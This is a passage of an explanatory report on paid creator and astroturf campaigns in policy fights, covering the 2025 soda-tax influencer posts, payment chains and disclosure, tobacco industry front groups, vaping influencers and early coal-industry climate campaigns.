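# Paid Creator Campaigns in Science Policy Fights, from Tobacco to AI

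## How a paid creator campaign works

In a paid creator campaign, a sponsor pays several creators to spread a message about policy. A creator, or influencer, is a person who publishes to an online following and can earn money from it. The sponsor may be a company, trade association, government body, political committee or advocacy group. It often hires a marketing firm, known as an intermediary agency, to recruit, brief and pay the creators.

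Some of these campaigns are also astroturfing, which makes an organised and funded effort look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. In others, the creator discloses to the audience that the message is paid for and, if the disclosure is full, who paid. Sponsors have used paid creators, astroturfing or both in fights over tobacco, climate, vaccines and cryptocurrency. In 2025 and 2026, two opposed camps in AI policy, AI industry groups and AI safety groups, also paid creators. AI industry groups are political and advocacy bodies that are funded by AI companies, executives or investors and favour light or solely federal regulation. AI safety groups are nonprofits that warn of severe risks from advanced AI and favour stronger limits on it.

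### The soda posts of March 2025

About one in eight Americans receives SNAP benefits, the grocery aid often called food stamps. In early 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and lawmakers in several states wanted to stop recipients from spending the money on soda, and the idea was popular on the American right. Then, around 20 March, several pro-Trump accounts on X opposed it. They included the commentators Ian Miles Cheong and Eric Daugherty, the comedian Chad Prather, and Clown World, a meme account with over three million followers. Their posts used nearly identical wording, and many mentioned that Donald Trump likes Diet Coke. The Bulwark's *MAGA Influencers May Have Been Paid to Break With RFK* noted that Cheong had said a few years earlier that Coca-Cola wanted Americans "fat and addicted to sugar".

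Other conservatives exposed the campaign. Blake Marnell, a pro-Trump personality, posted the messages side by side on 21 March. A day later the conservative journalist Nick Sortor published what he said were texts and a campaign brief (the instructions creators follow) from Influenceable, an agency that recruits young conservative creators. The brief, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Influencers Caught Red-Handed Shilling for Big Soda*, supplied pictures of Trump with a Diet Coke and described the restrictions as "an overreach that unfairly targets consumer choice". Sortor said the pay ranged from several hundred dollars to more than $1,000 a post, according to The Maine Wire (2025). Riley Gaines, a contributor to the conservative group Turning Point USA, said she had turned down an offer.

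Daugherty deleted his posts and apologised ("That was dumb of me"). Clown World said that it had taken its post down within an hour, withdrawn from the campaign and never been paid, thereby acknowledging that a campaign existed. Prather told The Bulwark that he took no money, but he had also deleted his posts and so probably lost any fee he was due. Influenceable did not respond.

The sponsor's identity is much less certain. Suspicion fell on the American Beverage Association, the soda makers' trade group, because the posts resembled its arguments. The Daily Wire's *Soda Lobby Group American Beverage Denies Paying Influencers To Fight SNAP Restrictions* reported the association's denial that it or its consultants had authorised or coordinated the posts. At that point, nobody had tied the group to them directly. In October 2025 a Guardian investigation, reprinted as Food Industry Network's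 *Inside the Republican network behind big soda’s bid to pit Maga against*, named the association as the leader of a wider influence effort that featured hired MAGA influencers. That does not establish that the association bought these particular posts, which it had denied. Amateur investigators had exposed the creators in two days, but the money was harder to trace because it can pass through many intermediaries.

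### The payment chain

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights nonprofit, has mapped this industry. Its map, described in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026), connects political and government actors, intermediaries, creators, platforms and audiences. It shows three kinds of link among them: money; power, access and influence; and rules. A full chain runs from sponsor to nonprofit, agency, talent manager, creator, platform and viewer, though many campaigns skip a step or two.

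The sponsor knows the campaign's aim and budget, but how much the public can learn depends partly on the sponsor's legal form. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must report its donors. A dark-money group, often a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, is politically active but does not have to name its donors publicly. Many sponsors in science and technology fights stick to issue advocacy, which is paid speech that discusses a policy without urging a vote for or against a candidate. Election-spending rules mostly do not cover issue advocacy, which includes the soda posts.

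The money may next go through a nonprofit. Some nonprofits act as fiscal sponsors, taking in and managing donations for projects that lack a legal structure of their own. *Left-Wing Dark Money Outfit Accused of Trying to Buy Social Media Influencers*, from the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, points out that this lets donors support a project without revealing which one they fund. AlterNet's *It's a racket*, summarising a New York Times report, gives nonprofit money as one reason the agencies that hire creators barely appear in federal election records.

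A front group is an organisation that speaks as independent while an interested party funds or directs it, and not every nonprofit in the chain fits that description. Fang (2025) reports in *Sugary Soda Industry's Covert Influencer Campaign Falls Apart* that when New York City tried to limit the size of sugary drinks, the civil-rights organisation NAACP opposed the rule without disclosing its financial connections to Coca-Cola. This is a borderline case, because the NAACP had a long history and its own members, but its audience, like a front group's, was not told of its connections to an interested party. Fang also recalls a clearer case of astroturfing in San Francisco in 2012, when the industry paid people up to $13 an hour to attend rallies against a soda tax, according to ABC News.

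The money then passes through agencies, sometimes several in a row. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times investigation, traces $21,500 from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California to Josh Greene, a left-wing creator with nearly 800,000 followers. The campaign hired a digital strategy firm, Group Project, which hired a Los Angeles company, Gutsy Media. Gutsy Media then paid Greene through UnderCurrent Media, the talent agency that represents him. Reporters could trace these payments only because California requires campaigns to report what their vendors pay other vendors, which campaigns for federal office don't have to do.

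Each firm in such a chain knows its own client and can treat disclosure as somebody else's job. UnderCurrent also represents Avery Cyrus, a lifestyle creator who received $25,000 from another candidate for governor, Katie Porter, for what appeared to be a single post. UnderCurrent's chief executive said nobody had asked the firm to oversee disclosure or given it any instructions on the subject.

Creators know the brief and the fee, but they don't always know the funder. In June 2026, an agency called Activate HQ offered Kendall Boyle, who has about 21,000 TikTok followers in Michigan, money for videos about rising costs. When she asked who the funder was, the agency named Majority Forward, a dark-money group linked to a Democratic super PAC. It also told her that the videos would carry no paid-partnership label and would not mention Majority Forward. The group later said that the agency's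 email explained the federal rules and that the group had followed them. By contrast, the YouTubers who made videos for Tenet Media in 2024 insisted that they had not known where the money came from after Tenet turned out to be a Kremlin operation. Some of them had been paid millions of dollars each, according to The Bulwark.

The platform often knows the least about who has been paid, because the money doesn't pass through it. Nichols and Spencer's *Defining Online Paid Content* separates advertisements, which a sponsor buys from the platform, from influencer posts, for which the creator takes payment elsewhere. The platform has a record of the advertisements but depends on creators to disclose the paid posts. Some creators avoid the platforms' own disclosure labels because the labels can trigger automatic enforcement against political ads, according to CDT findings reported in CADE Project's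 *New CDT report maps how influencers are reshaping US political messaging*. TikTok bans paid political posts altogether. One creator whom Porter paid said that he and the campaign had agreed to disclose in the comments so that TikTok would not remove the video. The Times found seven disclosures of Porter's payments in a hidden section for comments that TikTok flags as potentially offensive.

The viewer, at the end of all this, sees a familiar person giving an opinion.

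Governments use the same chain. New York City pays creators to explain voting, health care and sanitation. Schiffrin (2026), in *Bodega cats, voting rights, and freezing the rent*, found that the city's payments through marketing agencies were not transparent and that creators disclosed them inconsistently in their videos. Most people would call those messages public information, so a lack of transparency doesn't prove that a campaign's cause is bad.

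### Forms of payment

The simplest arrangement is a fee per post, and there is no standard rate. In 2023 Influenceable offered creators $50 to share a post by Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general then facing an impeachment trial, as The Texas Tribune (2023) reported. Steyer's campaign paid Carlos Eduardo Espina, who has over 14 million TikTok followers, $400,000 in total. Prices may also depend on who is paying, though the evidence here is one person's account. *The Influencer Economy Is Political Infrastructure*, by emilyinyourphone, repeats a claim by Maria Comstock, who interviews former spies on TikTok, that before the 2024 election the left offered her $2,000 for a video and the right offered her $36,000 for the same video.

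Some sponsors pay by results. Earlier Influenceable campaigns offered hundreds of dollars a post plus a bonus for views, according to Rich Life's *#WarOnSoda*. Under a fee per click, the sponsor pays only when a follower opens a link, such as one to a petition. The creator earns nothing if nobody clicks, and so has a motive to make the message as rousing as possible.

Under a retainer, a sponsor pays for a relationship with a creator that lasts months. The best-known case is Chorus, a programme for Democratic-leaning creators that the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed in WIRED in August 2025. It paid up to $8,000 a month, according to the New York Post (2025), and the money came through the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large liberal dark-money group. By Lorenz's account, which The Daily Signal relayed, the terms included a secrecy clause and regular check-ins on messaging. The fund disputed this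 account, saying that it was only the fiscal sponsor and processed donations from others, that Chorus did not pay creators to support candidates, and that creators "have always been encouraged to talk about their involvement". Chorus could have encouraged creators to talk and still had a secrecy clause, but a creator who had signed one would take a risk by relying on that encouragement.

Retainers and similar programmes do not always come with a script. Nate Lubin, who runs a creator programme, said in PolCommTech's *Political Influencers with Nate Lubin* that his team sends creators fact-checked briefs on topical subjects every month, often with material from expert nonprofits, and that the creators make their own videos from them. This gives creators much more room than the soda brief did, though the sponsor still has a say in which subjects come up.

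Grants and residential fellowships are looser still. A grant supports a creator's channel or project and may not require any particular post. A residential fellowship brings creators together in one place and provides lodging, teaching and introductions. Nichols and Spencer count gifts, access and opportunities as payment alongside cash, which seems right, since a creator's career can depend on them. In June 2023 Influenceable hosted about a dozen young conservatives in Fort Worth for a few days of parties and meetings with political figures, including a Texas oil billionaire. Over the following weeks, ten people who attended posted at least 50 times about the film *Sound of Freedom*, often with the same talking points. The Texas Tribune did not establish that anyone had paid for those posts, and with this kind of event it may be impossible to distinguish hospitality from a fee.

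In bulk posting, a sponsor pays many little-known people small sums for hundreds of near-identical videos, hoping a few will spread, instead of hiring a star. SideShift, one company that supplies these creators, lists a starter plan in *A plan for every stage of growth* at $210 a month, billed yearly. The plan allows up to 15 creators to work at once and tracks spending per 1,000 views. The Times identified at least 87 people registered with SideShift who had taken part in campaigns for one of three Democratic candidates, mostly without acknowledging any payment. SideShift says it advises creators to follow whatever disclosure rules apply. In *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, Bensinger and Thompson (2026) found that a progressive group had paid more than 100 creators up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. They also report that similar campaigns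 in 2026 called for tighter regulation of AI.

### Payment, concealment and falsehood

Critics of these campaigns tend to conflate three complaints: that a creator took money, hid the payment, and said something untrue. A creator can take money without hiding it or saying anything untrue, and can say something untrue without being paid.

In February 2026, Kevin Ortega-Rojas, who explains the news to half a million Instagram followers, published a post openly labeled as a partnership with Kalshi, a betting platform. The deal was worth nearly $10,000 to him. Followers objected to the deal itself and accused him of selling out, and he took the post down within an hour, he told Columbia Journalism Review for *‘It’s Really Hard to Give Up That Kind of Money’* (2026).

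Greene took $3,500 from a super PAC backing Senator Ed Markey and published videos attacking Markey's opponent without disclosing the payment in them. He says he accepts money only from candidates he would support anyway, and that may well be true. Viewers might still have agreed with every word if they had known about the payment, but without knowing, they could not decide how much to discount what he said.

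One example of falsehood is "Drew", one of the $30-a-post creators, who complained on TikTok about grocery prices near Dallas. One of his videos drew nearly three million views. His real name was Alex Forrester, and he later admitted that he did not live in Texas. A "paid" label would not have corrected the falsehood, because the videos presented an invented life as real.

Sortor said the soda posts had led readers to believe a general soda ban was coming. That charge is weak, because the posts that news outlets quoted do mention SNAP. People reasonably disagree about whether the state should limit what people buy with benefits. The charge that creators concealed payment is much stronger. Any creator who posted for money without disclosing it left followers thinking that several independent people had reached the same view in the same week.

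Many political creators appear willing to hide a fee. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, invented a consulting firm and emailed 60 of them an offer of up to $2,000 for a TikTok video backing a congressional candidate, if they kept the payment secret. According to Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026), 21 replied that they were interested and did not object to the secrecy, and five declined. Fewer than that 35% would probably have gone on to publish a video.

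### Why sponsors hire creators

Followers feel that they know a creator they have never met, which researchers call a parasocial relationship. A creator's recommendation feels more like a friend's advice than an advertisement, and CDT's researchers say that audiences see creators as trusted messengers who are more in touch with them than traditional news sources. Most Americans now get at least some of their news from creators, and young people are especially likely to do so. A sponsor who wants to reach people under 30 about a food rule or a technology bill therefore has an obvious reason to hire creators.

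Creators also have audiences already sorted by interest, place or identity. Goodwin, Joseff and colleagues (2023), in *Political Relational Influencers*, describe this as a reason campaigns use creators. A cooking channel or a travel diary gives a sponsor access to people who avoid politics. Fang, in *Is your favorite influencer’s opinion bought and sold?*, describes a covert effort for Kamala Harris in 2024, funded by Democratic donors, that involved more than 500 creators, some of them known for comedy or cooking videos.

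The Times found that paid support from creators costs significantly less than traditional advertising such as television spots. Agencies that sell this service promote it heavily. Campaigns & Elections' *The Influencer Playbook Campaigns Can’t Afford to Ignore in 2026*, whose author reports running over 700 creator campaigns in a year, calls influencers "infrastructure".

Prices are low partly because of creators' own finances. Creators who cover the news are still trying to build sustainable businesses, and platform rules and advertisers' guidelines make that harder (Mercante, 2026, *Creators say it's difficult to make money from news*). Ortega-Rojas earns about as much as a junior or mid-level newsroom journalist. Payment for the Kalshi post would have covered two months' rent.

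## Tobacco: industry-run smokers' groups and paid influencers

By the late 1980s, politicians and the public discounted what American cigarette makers said in their own name, and local campaigners were winning smoke-free laws in town after town. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) quotes a 1989 Philip Morris document that proposed a way round this. The company would speak sometimes as itself and sometimes as independent scientists or businessmen, "and, finally, we will need to speak as the smoker".

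Its rival RJ Reynolds had already started. *Building A "Public Constituency"* on SourceWatch, a wiki critical of corporate public relations, describes the company's 1987 plan "to foster the largest, most vocal constituency of individuals in America" against smoking bans and cigarette taxes. Field coordinators recruited smokers, retailers, growers and industry employees. They called the meetings and supplied the agendas, petitions and telephone scripts. One coordinator's progress report, described in SourceWatch's *Smokers Rights Groups*, recorded poor turnout and a few small successes.

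### The National Smokers Alliance

Philip Morris began a bigger effort in 1993, when it created the National Smokers Alliance with the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller. Philip Morris supplied the idea and almost all the money. The Alliance's president, Thomas Humber, had handled the Philip Morris account at Burson-Marsteller and had earlier worked for another cigarette maker, Brown & Williamson. The Alliance presented itself as independent, and its materials did not name its corporate funders.

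The National Smokers Alliance recruited members through newspaper advertisements and paid recruiters. SourceWatch's *National Smokers Alliance* reprints a 1994 article from the newsletter PR Watch, which took many of its details from the Alliance's own bulletin. Full-page advertisements gave a free phone number, and callers got three months of the bulletin and ten cards for signing up friends. They also got stickers to leave in restaurants, with a blank space for the amount that "a smoker" had just spent there. The Alliance paid hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed students, to enrol members in bars and bowling alleys. By the Alliance's own account, 180 recruiters in Chicago signed up more than 40,000 people in two months.

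The Alliance claimed more than 300,000 members by mid-1994, about 0.6% of the 50 million smokers it said it spoke for. Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of corporations, reported in 1996 that internal Philip Morris memos put the Alliance's budget at roughly $11 million a year. Recruits were asked for $10, so dues would have come to $3 million even if all 300,000 had paid.

Members' main job was to write letters. In 1994 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, proposed restricting smoking at work, and the Alliance sent a mailing to hundreds of thousands of smokers urging them to object. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) reports that the proposal drew more than 115,000 comments, most of which the tobacco industry had solicited. Officials would have had trouble telling how many of the writers would have objected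 without being asked.

In California, a different firm used a reported $500,000 from Philip Morris to set up Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. The group collected signatures for a ballot measure that would have overridden hundreds of stronger local smoking rules. People who signed because of the group's name were helping to weaken the restrictions they wanted. Voters rejected the measure in November 1994.

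The Alliance was well funded, but *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007), a history of the group, found that its efforts to weaken regulations and taxes worked only in some campaigns. Smokers' groups in general did little to stop local smoke-free laws. By July 1999 Philip Morris had withdrawn its support, and Humber wrote to Lorillard, another cigarette company, to ask for funding. The Alliance's national operations ended that year.

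### Campaigns that kept quiet about tobacco

A smokers' group has an obvious connection to cigarettes, so reporters and officials knew where to look for its sponsor. Two other campaigns avoided that connection by hardly mentioning tobacco. They drew on advice to move the argument from health to government intrusion, which SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry public relations strategies* traces to 1978.

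APCO Associates, a public relations firm, set up the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition for Philip Morris in 1993, shortly after the Environmental Protection Agency classed secondhand smoke as a human carcinogen. Philip Morris wanted to discredit that finding without appearing to defend cigarettes, so the coalition attacked "junk science" broadly and took up other industries' disputes with regulators. The company and its allies also promoted new standards of evidence. Under one proposed standard, regulators would disregard any exposure that less than doubled the risk of a disease. Secondhand smoke raises a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by 20% to 30%. That increase causes many deaths in a large population, but it would have automatically failed the test. Asking for better evidence is reasonable in itself, and some of the scientists who lent their names may have wanted only that.

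Get Government Off Our Back was less openly about tobacco. It grew out of an RJ Reynolds advertisement of June 1994, in which a man standing by a pickup truck said he wanted the government off his back. That October the public relations firm Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin proposed building a coalition around the slogan. Working from about 200 documents, Apollonio and Bero found that the first press release listed 11 North Carolina members, several of them tobacco growers and wholesalers. By 1995 a national list of 39 organisations had replaced that one. None had an obvious tobacco connection, but at least 18 had taken tobacco money and three more had split off from groups that had.

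The coalition told the public that its strength "is, and will remain, at the grass-roots level". It held rallies in 12 states in March 1995. RJ Reynolds recruited a Florida state senator, Mario Diaz-Balart, to speak at one of them, with "no mention of tobacco" in the discussion. People from the allied groups signed opinion articles the company had written. By early 1996 the threat of regulation had receded and the coalition had disappeared from the company's records, except for a note about an ally running for office in Nevada.

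Apollonio and Bero call the coalition, which RJ Reynolds paid for, an apparently "unqualified success", but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The House of Representatives did pass a freeze on new regulations in February 1995, in language nearly matching the coalition's resolution, but they found nothing to show whether anyone copied it deliberately. OSHA did not withdraw its smoking proposal until December 2001. The other regulation the coalition opposed, the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco, failed in 2000 because the industry sued and won in the Supreme Court. Apollonio and Bero acknowledge that, without interviews with policymakers, they can't be sure how much influence the coalition had.

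Some of the coalition's members were real organisations. Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market group, opposed many kinds of taxes and regulation and also took money from oil, chemical and drug companies. It would probably have existed without the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies gave it at least $5.3 million between 1991 and 2002, and the money seems to have affected which issues it worked on. When President Clinton proposed a cigarette tax to help fund health care, Philip Morris put $400,000 into the group's campaign aimed at wavering Democrats on a key House committee. None of this was necessarily illegal. Tobacco Tactics' *Think Tanks* lists organisations around the world that supported the industry's positions, many of which took its money without publicising it, and notes that none of them has broken any law.

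### The policy dystopia model

Ulucanlar and colleagues built a general account of tobacco lobbying from 65 papers on fights over taxes and marketing rules. They coded the arguments and techniques, then looked at how the two worked together.

In their arguments, companies predict a "policy dystopia" in which a proposed health measure destroys jobs, feeds smuggling, provokes expensive lawsuits and punishes the poor without reducing smoking. Different speakers deliver different parts of this prediction. For example, an economist talks about lost jobs, a police officer talks about smuggling, and a concerned citizen objects to the nanny state. To an outsider, this can look like several parts of society reaching the same conclusion independently.

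To find those speakers, companies recruit and sometimes fabricate coalitions. Growers and distributors are easy to recruit because they make their living from tobacco. Bars, hotels and petrol stations need persuading that their sales depend on it. An organisation with no commercial stake will join only if the companies support its cause, and the researchers found more than 50 such alliances. Trade unions, for instance, joined in opposing excise taxes, and women's groups accepted help with work on domestic violence. The companies usually attracted these allies with money, by paying membership fees or funding projects or training. Where an open connection would have embarrassed the ally, the companies used a go-between. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's US lobbying body, set up a labour committee in 1983 partly so that unions would not have to deal with cigarette companies directly.

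In fabrication, the companies use new or existing organisations as front groups. The researchers identified at least 15 such groups. Once a coalition exists, its sponsor provides media training, petition templates, letter-writing instructions and politicians' phone numbers, much as an agency today sends creators a brief. Less often, companies try to divide their opponents. For example, some of their support for domestic-violence campaigns was meant to keep women's organisations neutral on smoking.

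The model describes these methods well, but the arguments alone don't show manipulation. Anyone who opposes a policy may say that it will cost too much and achieve too little, and sometimes they are right. Cigarette taxes do take a larger share of a poor smoker's income than of a rich one's. Ulucanlar and colleagues began by rejecting the assumption that corporate lobbying is honest and cooperative, so their model doesn't test it. Most of their papers concern rich countries, and some of the events go back to the 1970s. The stronger evidence of deception concerns who was speaking and who had paid them.

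### How the hidden funding came out

Journalists linked the National Smokers Alliance to Burson-Marsteller almost at once, though they had no access to the internal budgets and plans. In May 1994 the National Journal wrote that the group looked increasingly like a subsidiary of the firm, and PR Watch published its account a few months later.

American states sued the cigarette companies over the cost of treating sick smokers, and the resulting court cases and settlements forced the companies to open their files. In *The Tobacco Industry Documents*, a guide for the World Health Organization, Hirschhorn puts the 1998 release at six million documents, or more than 35 million pages. The archive has since grown to over 14 million documents.

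The files were public, but someone still had to search them. Get Government Off Our Back began in 1994, and the earliest publication Apollonio and Bero found that identified it as an industry front group appeared in 2002. They published their own full history of it in 2007. A reporter could have started investigating much sooner, because the coalition's first press release listed the tobacco growers among its members.

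The federal government brought its own case in September 1999. The US Department of Justice's *First Amended Complaint for Damages and Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* sought to recover what the government had spent on illnesses caused by the companies' "fraudulent and tortious conduct". Philip Morris had tried to prevent the suit, and Citizens for a Sound Economy helped by generating several thousand calls to Congress. The court dismissed the claims for medical costs but let the government proceed under a racketeering law written for organised crime. In 2006, 13 years after the Alliance's founding, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major cigarette companies and their affiliated organisations had run a continuing racketeering enterprise to defraud the public. The case was mainly about what they had told people about smoking and health, so the ruling did not make it illegal to fund a smokers'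 group. The companies did not begin publishing the corrective statements that Kessler ordered until November 2017.

Much of the research on these campaigns has a sponsor too. The American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking group created under the states' settlement, paid for part of Apollonio and Bero's work and for SourceWatch's tobacco pages. The foundation, now called Truth Initiative, employs the researchers behind the vaping study described below. These sources disclose their funding, and readers can check the industry documents themselves.

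### From smokers' groups to influencers

The states' settlement also restricted cigarette advertising, but it did not cover vapes or social media. In August 2018 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the US. They alleged that four multinational tobacco companies had enlisted young creators around the world to promote cigarettes in posts that looked spontaneous. Philip Morris International, one of the four, suspended its influencer campaigns in May 2019 after Reuters found that it was using a 21-year-old Russian creator to promote a device that heats tobacco. The company's own rules set a minimum age of 25. A month later the FTC and the Food and Drug Administration sent warning letters to four makers of e-liquid, the fluid used in vapes, over influencers' posts that carried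 no nicotine warning.

Facebook and Instagram also barred paid promotion of tobacco and vaping products in 2019. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) notes that the ban is hard to enforce, and a study of Instagram posts from 2021 supports this. For *Examining influencer compliance with advertising regulations in branded vaping content on Instagram* (2023), Silver, Bertrand and colleagues searched for creators as a vaping brand might, using Google to find lists that named 575 vaping influencers. They kept the 54 public, active accounts with at least 100,000 followers, and in October 2021 they began downloading up to ten of each account's latest posts from that year. Of the 360 posts, 262 were about vaping, and the researchers classed 186 as unambiguous advertisements for a brand.

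Only one post met the FTC's guidelines on disclosing a paid relationship. Fifty had a health warning, but only eight met the FDA's guidelines, which require the warning to cover at least a fifth of the image. The FTC figure probably overstates how many creators were concealing a fee. The researchers saw no contracts and inferred payment from the content and the creators' presence on the lists. Their 54 accounts also included some brands and shops, whose commercial interest viewers could easily guess. And because the sample consisted of large accounts that were easy to find and hire, it does not represent vaping creators in general. Still, paid creators had a good reason not to disclose the payment, since doing so would have meant admitting to a promotion that Instagram prohibited.

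*The Impact of Influencers on Cigar Promotions* (Wu, Harlow and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,700 TikTok videos about cigars, with more than 159 million views in total. None of the descriptions carried the hashtags #ad or #sponsored. However, a hashtag search would miss spoken disclosures, and nobody knows how many of the videos had a sponsor. It is also unclear how many posts about nicotine pouches, small sachets that users tuck under the lip, are sponsored. Philip Morris International, which owns the leading American brand, Zyn, has said that it does not use influencers to promote it in the US. Fans still post about Zyn constantly, and disclosure rules don't apply to them if nobody has paid them.

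### Where selling and lobbying met

These posts advertised products. Neither study examined whether creators urged followers to oppose a law, so neither is evidence of a paid policy campaign. But tobacco companies have long used marketing to support their policy campaigns. In 1989, Philip Morris's customer magazine included a section comparing cigarette taxes with the taxes that provoked the Boston Tea Party.

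In Australia, political campaigning has been harder to separate from tobacco advertising. The country strictly limits tobacco advertising but exempts campaigns with a political purpose, according to *New image, same tactics* (Watts, Rose and colleagues, 2024). When the government announced plans to restrict vape sales to pharmacies, British American Tobacco (BAT) launched Responsible Vaping Australia, which called itself an education and research centre representing vape retailers. The group ran advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that called for vapes to be regulated like alcohol and tobacco, and aimed them at users interested in nightclubs, pubs and bars. The advertisements did not disclose the connection to BAT, which makes the Vuse vape. These users may well be more open to the political message, but they are also likely customers.

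The Australian Taxpayers' Alliance, which has links to BAT and Philip Morris International and also operates as Legalise Vaping Australia, joined the fight with full-page newspaper advertisements in 2024. The Australian Retailers Association had earlier signed a A$250,000 contract with Burson Cohn & Wolfe, the successor to the firm behind the National Smokers Alliance, to lobby on e-cigarettes. Burson also worked for Philip Morris International, and Watts and colleagues describe the retailers' campaign as indirect lobbying by the tobacco company. A shared agency alone does not prove that, and retailers had their own sales to protect. The convenience stores' association refused to tell a 2023 Senate inquiry how much tobacco and vaping money it received. The campaigns failed to stop the law, which passed in June 2024.

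### Smokers and vapers as a real constituency

Defenders of these groups can argue that smokers and vapers have their own interests and need someone to represent them. They clearly do have such interests. Smokers pay tobacco taxes and often have to smoke outside, and some employers refuse to hire them. *Introducing oral tobacco for tobacco harm reduction* argues that smokers in Europe and North America are almost never directly involved in making the policies that affect them, unlike people with diabetes or cystic fibrosis. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that anti-smoking campaigners dismiss anything smokers say in favour of their habit as a product of addiction. The case is stronger for vapers, because vaping can help people stop smoking. A British government programme, which has no commercial interest in cigarettes, gives smokers free vape starter kits.

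The industry's groups did not always represent smokers well. PR Watch reported in 1994 that half of smokers favoured stricter regulation of smoking, so the National Smokers Alliance could not have been speaking for all 50 million. Smokers also needed accurate information about the risks, including the risk to their families, but the groups' publications disputed the harm from secondhand smoke. The groups promoted smokers' interests when these matched the companies' interests, but on secondhand smoke, at least, they worked against smokers.

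The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is a more difficult case because it campaigned for laws to stop employers from rejecting smokers, which would have been a natural cause for it even without tobacco money. *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?* quotes a letter from an ACLU official saying that Philip Morris gave the organisation $75,000 a year for three years from 1988 for its work on civil liberties in the workplace, and that the two had worked closely on particular bills. Few newspaper readers would have learned of the grant. *Smoking or My Job?* examined American news coverage of employers who refuse to hire smokers and found that 21.6% of the items mentioned the ACLU or another libertarian organisation, while only 7.9% mentioned the tobacco industry.

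## Climate: front groups, hired supporters and fuel-company influencers

By the summer of 1988, American coal and electricity companies faced a threat much like the one that worried cigarette makers. NASA scientist James Hansen had told the Senate that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. Fred Palmer, who ran Western Fuels Association, a coal cooperative for power generators, then read in Sports Illustrated that burning fossil fuels had caused that year's heat and drought. If governments acted on climate change, coal plants would be an obvious first target.

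### A trial campaign in three cities, 1991

Palmer became vice president of the Information Council for the Environment (ICE), which began work two years before Philip Morris's "sound science" coalition. ICE's president, Gale Klappa, came from Southern Company, a large electric utility. The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, sponsored the project. *Distorting the Debate*, a critical case study from the mid-1990s, reprints many of ICE's internal papers. According to these papers, ICE aimed to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)" and budgeted $510,000 for a trial in three small media markets. If the trial worked, the utilities would take the campaign national.

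The planners wanted places that got most of their electricity from coal and were home to a member of the House Energy and Commerce or Ways and Means committee, both of which would have a say in climate legislation. They chose Fargo, North Dakota; Flagstaff, Arizona; and Bowling Green, Kentucky.

In February 1991 ICE commissioned a survey of whom people would believe. Respondents rated technical sources, such as environmental scientists and federal officials, most credible, with activists close behind and industry lower. Almost everyone could rate the local electric company, but few had heard of most individual experts. The utilities were therefore giving up a familiar name for an unknown one that people were more likely to trust. They considered four names to fit the initials ICE. In Truthout's *This Man Kick-Started the First Fossil Fuel-Funded Campaigns to Attack Climate Science*, the historian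 Naomi Oreskes says that one of these, Informed Citizens for the Environment, made the group look like a grassroots movement. But the letters ICE sent that May used "Information Council", which sounds more like a panel of experts.

The survey also identified two audiences, according to Climate Files' *1991 Information Council for the Environment Test Denial Campaign Plan and Survey*. One was older, less-educated men who did not usually look for information. The other was younger, low-income women who tended to think climate change was a real problem but were open to new ideas.

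Newspaper and radio advertisements ran for about four weeks in May and June. Some of the newspaper advertisements, collected in Climate Files' *1991 Information Council for the Environment Climate Denial Ad Campaign*, mocked people who wanted action ("Who told you the earth was warming…Chicken Little?"). A script for the radio host Rush Limbaugh and a newspaper advertisement both falsely claimed that Minneapolis was getting colder. Notes among the ICE papers record Minnesota's state climatologist as saying that 1990 was the city's fourth-warmest year. The notes are unsigned, so they don't prove that ICE knew this when it ran the advertisement.

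People who called or wrote in received a letter from Patrick Michaels or Robert Balling, two scientists who doubted that warming would be catastrophic. The letterhead named Klappa and Palmer along with their employers, so recipients could see that a utility and a coal group were involved. But the Edison Electric Institute assured Arizona Public Service, the utility that supplied Flagstaff, that it could dissociate itself from the campaign.

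ICE never went national. Palmer later said he had disliked treating the subject as a public relations problem, and that Western Fuels had left ICE to start the Greening Earth Society, which argued that more carbon dioxide would help plants. He had previously been more enthusiastic about the trial. DeSmog's *Information Council for the Environment (ICE)* cites his regret that ICE did not continue, because it had produced a "dramatic turnaround" in people's views. Palmer was one of the organisers, and his claim would have been difficult to prove. The February survey had found that some people changed their answers during the interview. Even a real shift in three small cities would be little evidence of an effect on federal policy.

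The trial was part of a larger effort. *The American electric utility industry's role in promoting climate denial* examined 188 documents from utilities and affiliated organisations and found that their messages before 1980 generally agreed with climate science. From 1990 to 2000, utility organisations founded and funded front groups that promoted doubt.

### Forged letters to Congress, 2009

In June 2009 the House of Representatives was about to vote on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity (ACCCE), a coal industry lobby, wanted changes to the bill and had hired the Hawthorn Group, a public relations firm. In *Testimony of Steve Miller* (2009), ACCCE's president described Hawthorn as the coalition's main consultant for grassroots outreach. Hawthorn hired Bonner & Associates, which specialised in finding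 local people and groups to contact politicians.

A congressional investigation later obtained the firms' papers. Mother Jones' *Inside Bonner's Climate Letter Forgeries* (2009) reports that Hawthorn hired Bonner by verbal contract on 10 June and sent it an email headed "Ready to Rumble" that listed seven Democrats to target. ACCCE paid Hawthorn nearly $3 million that year for outreach to community groups, according to Mother Jones. Bonner presumably received a small part of that for its few weeks of work.

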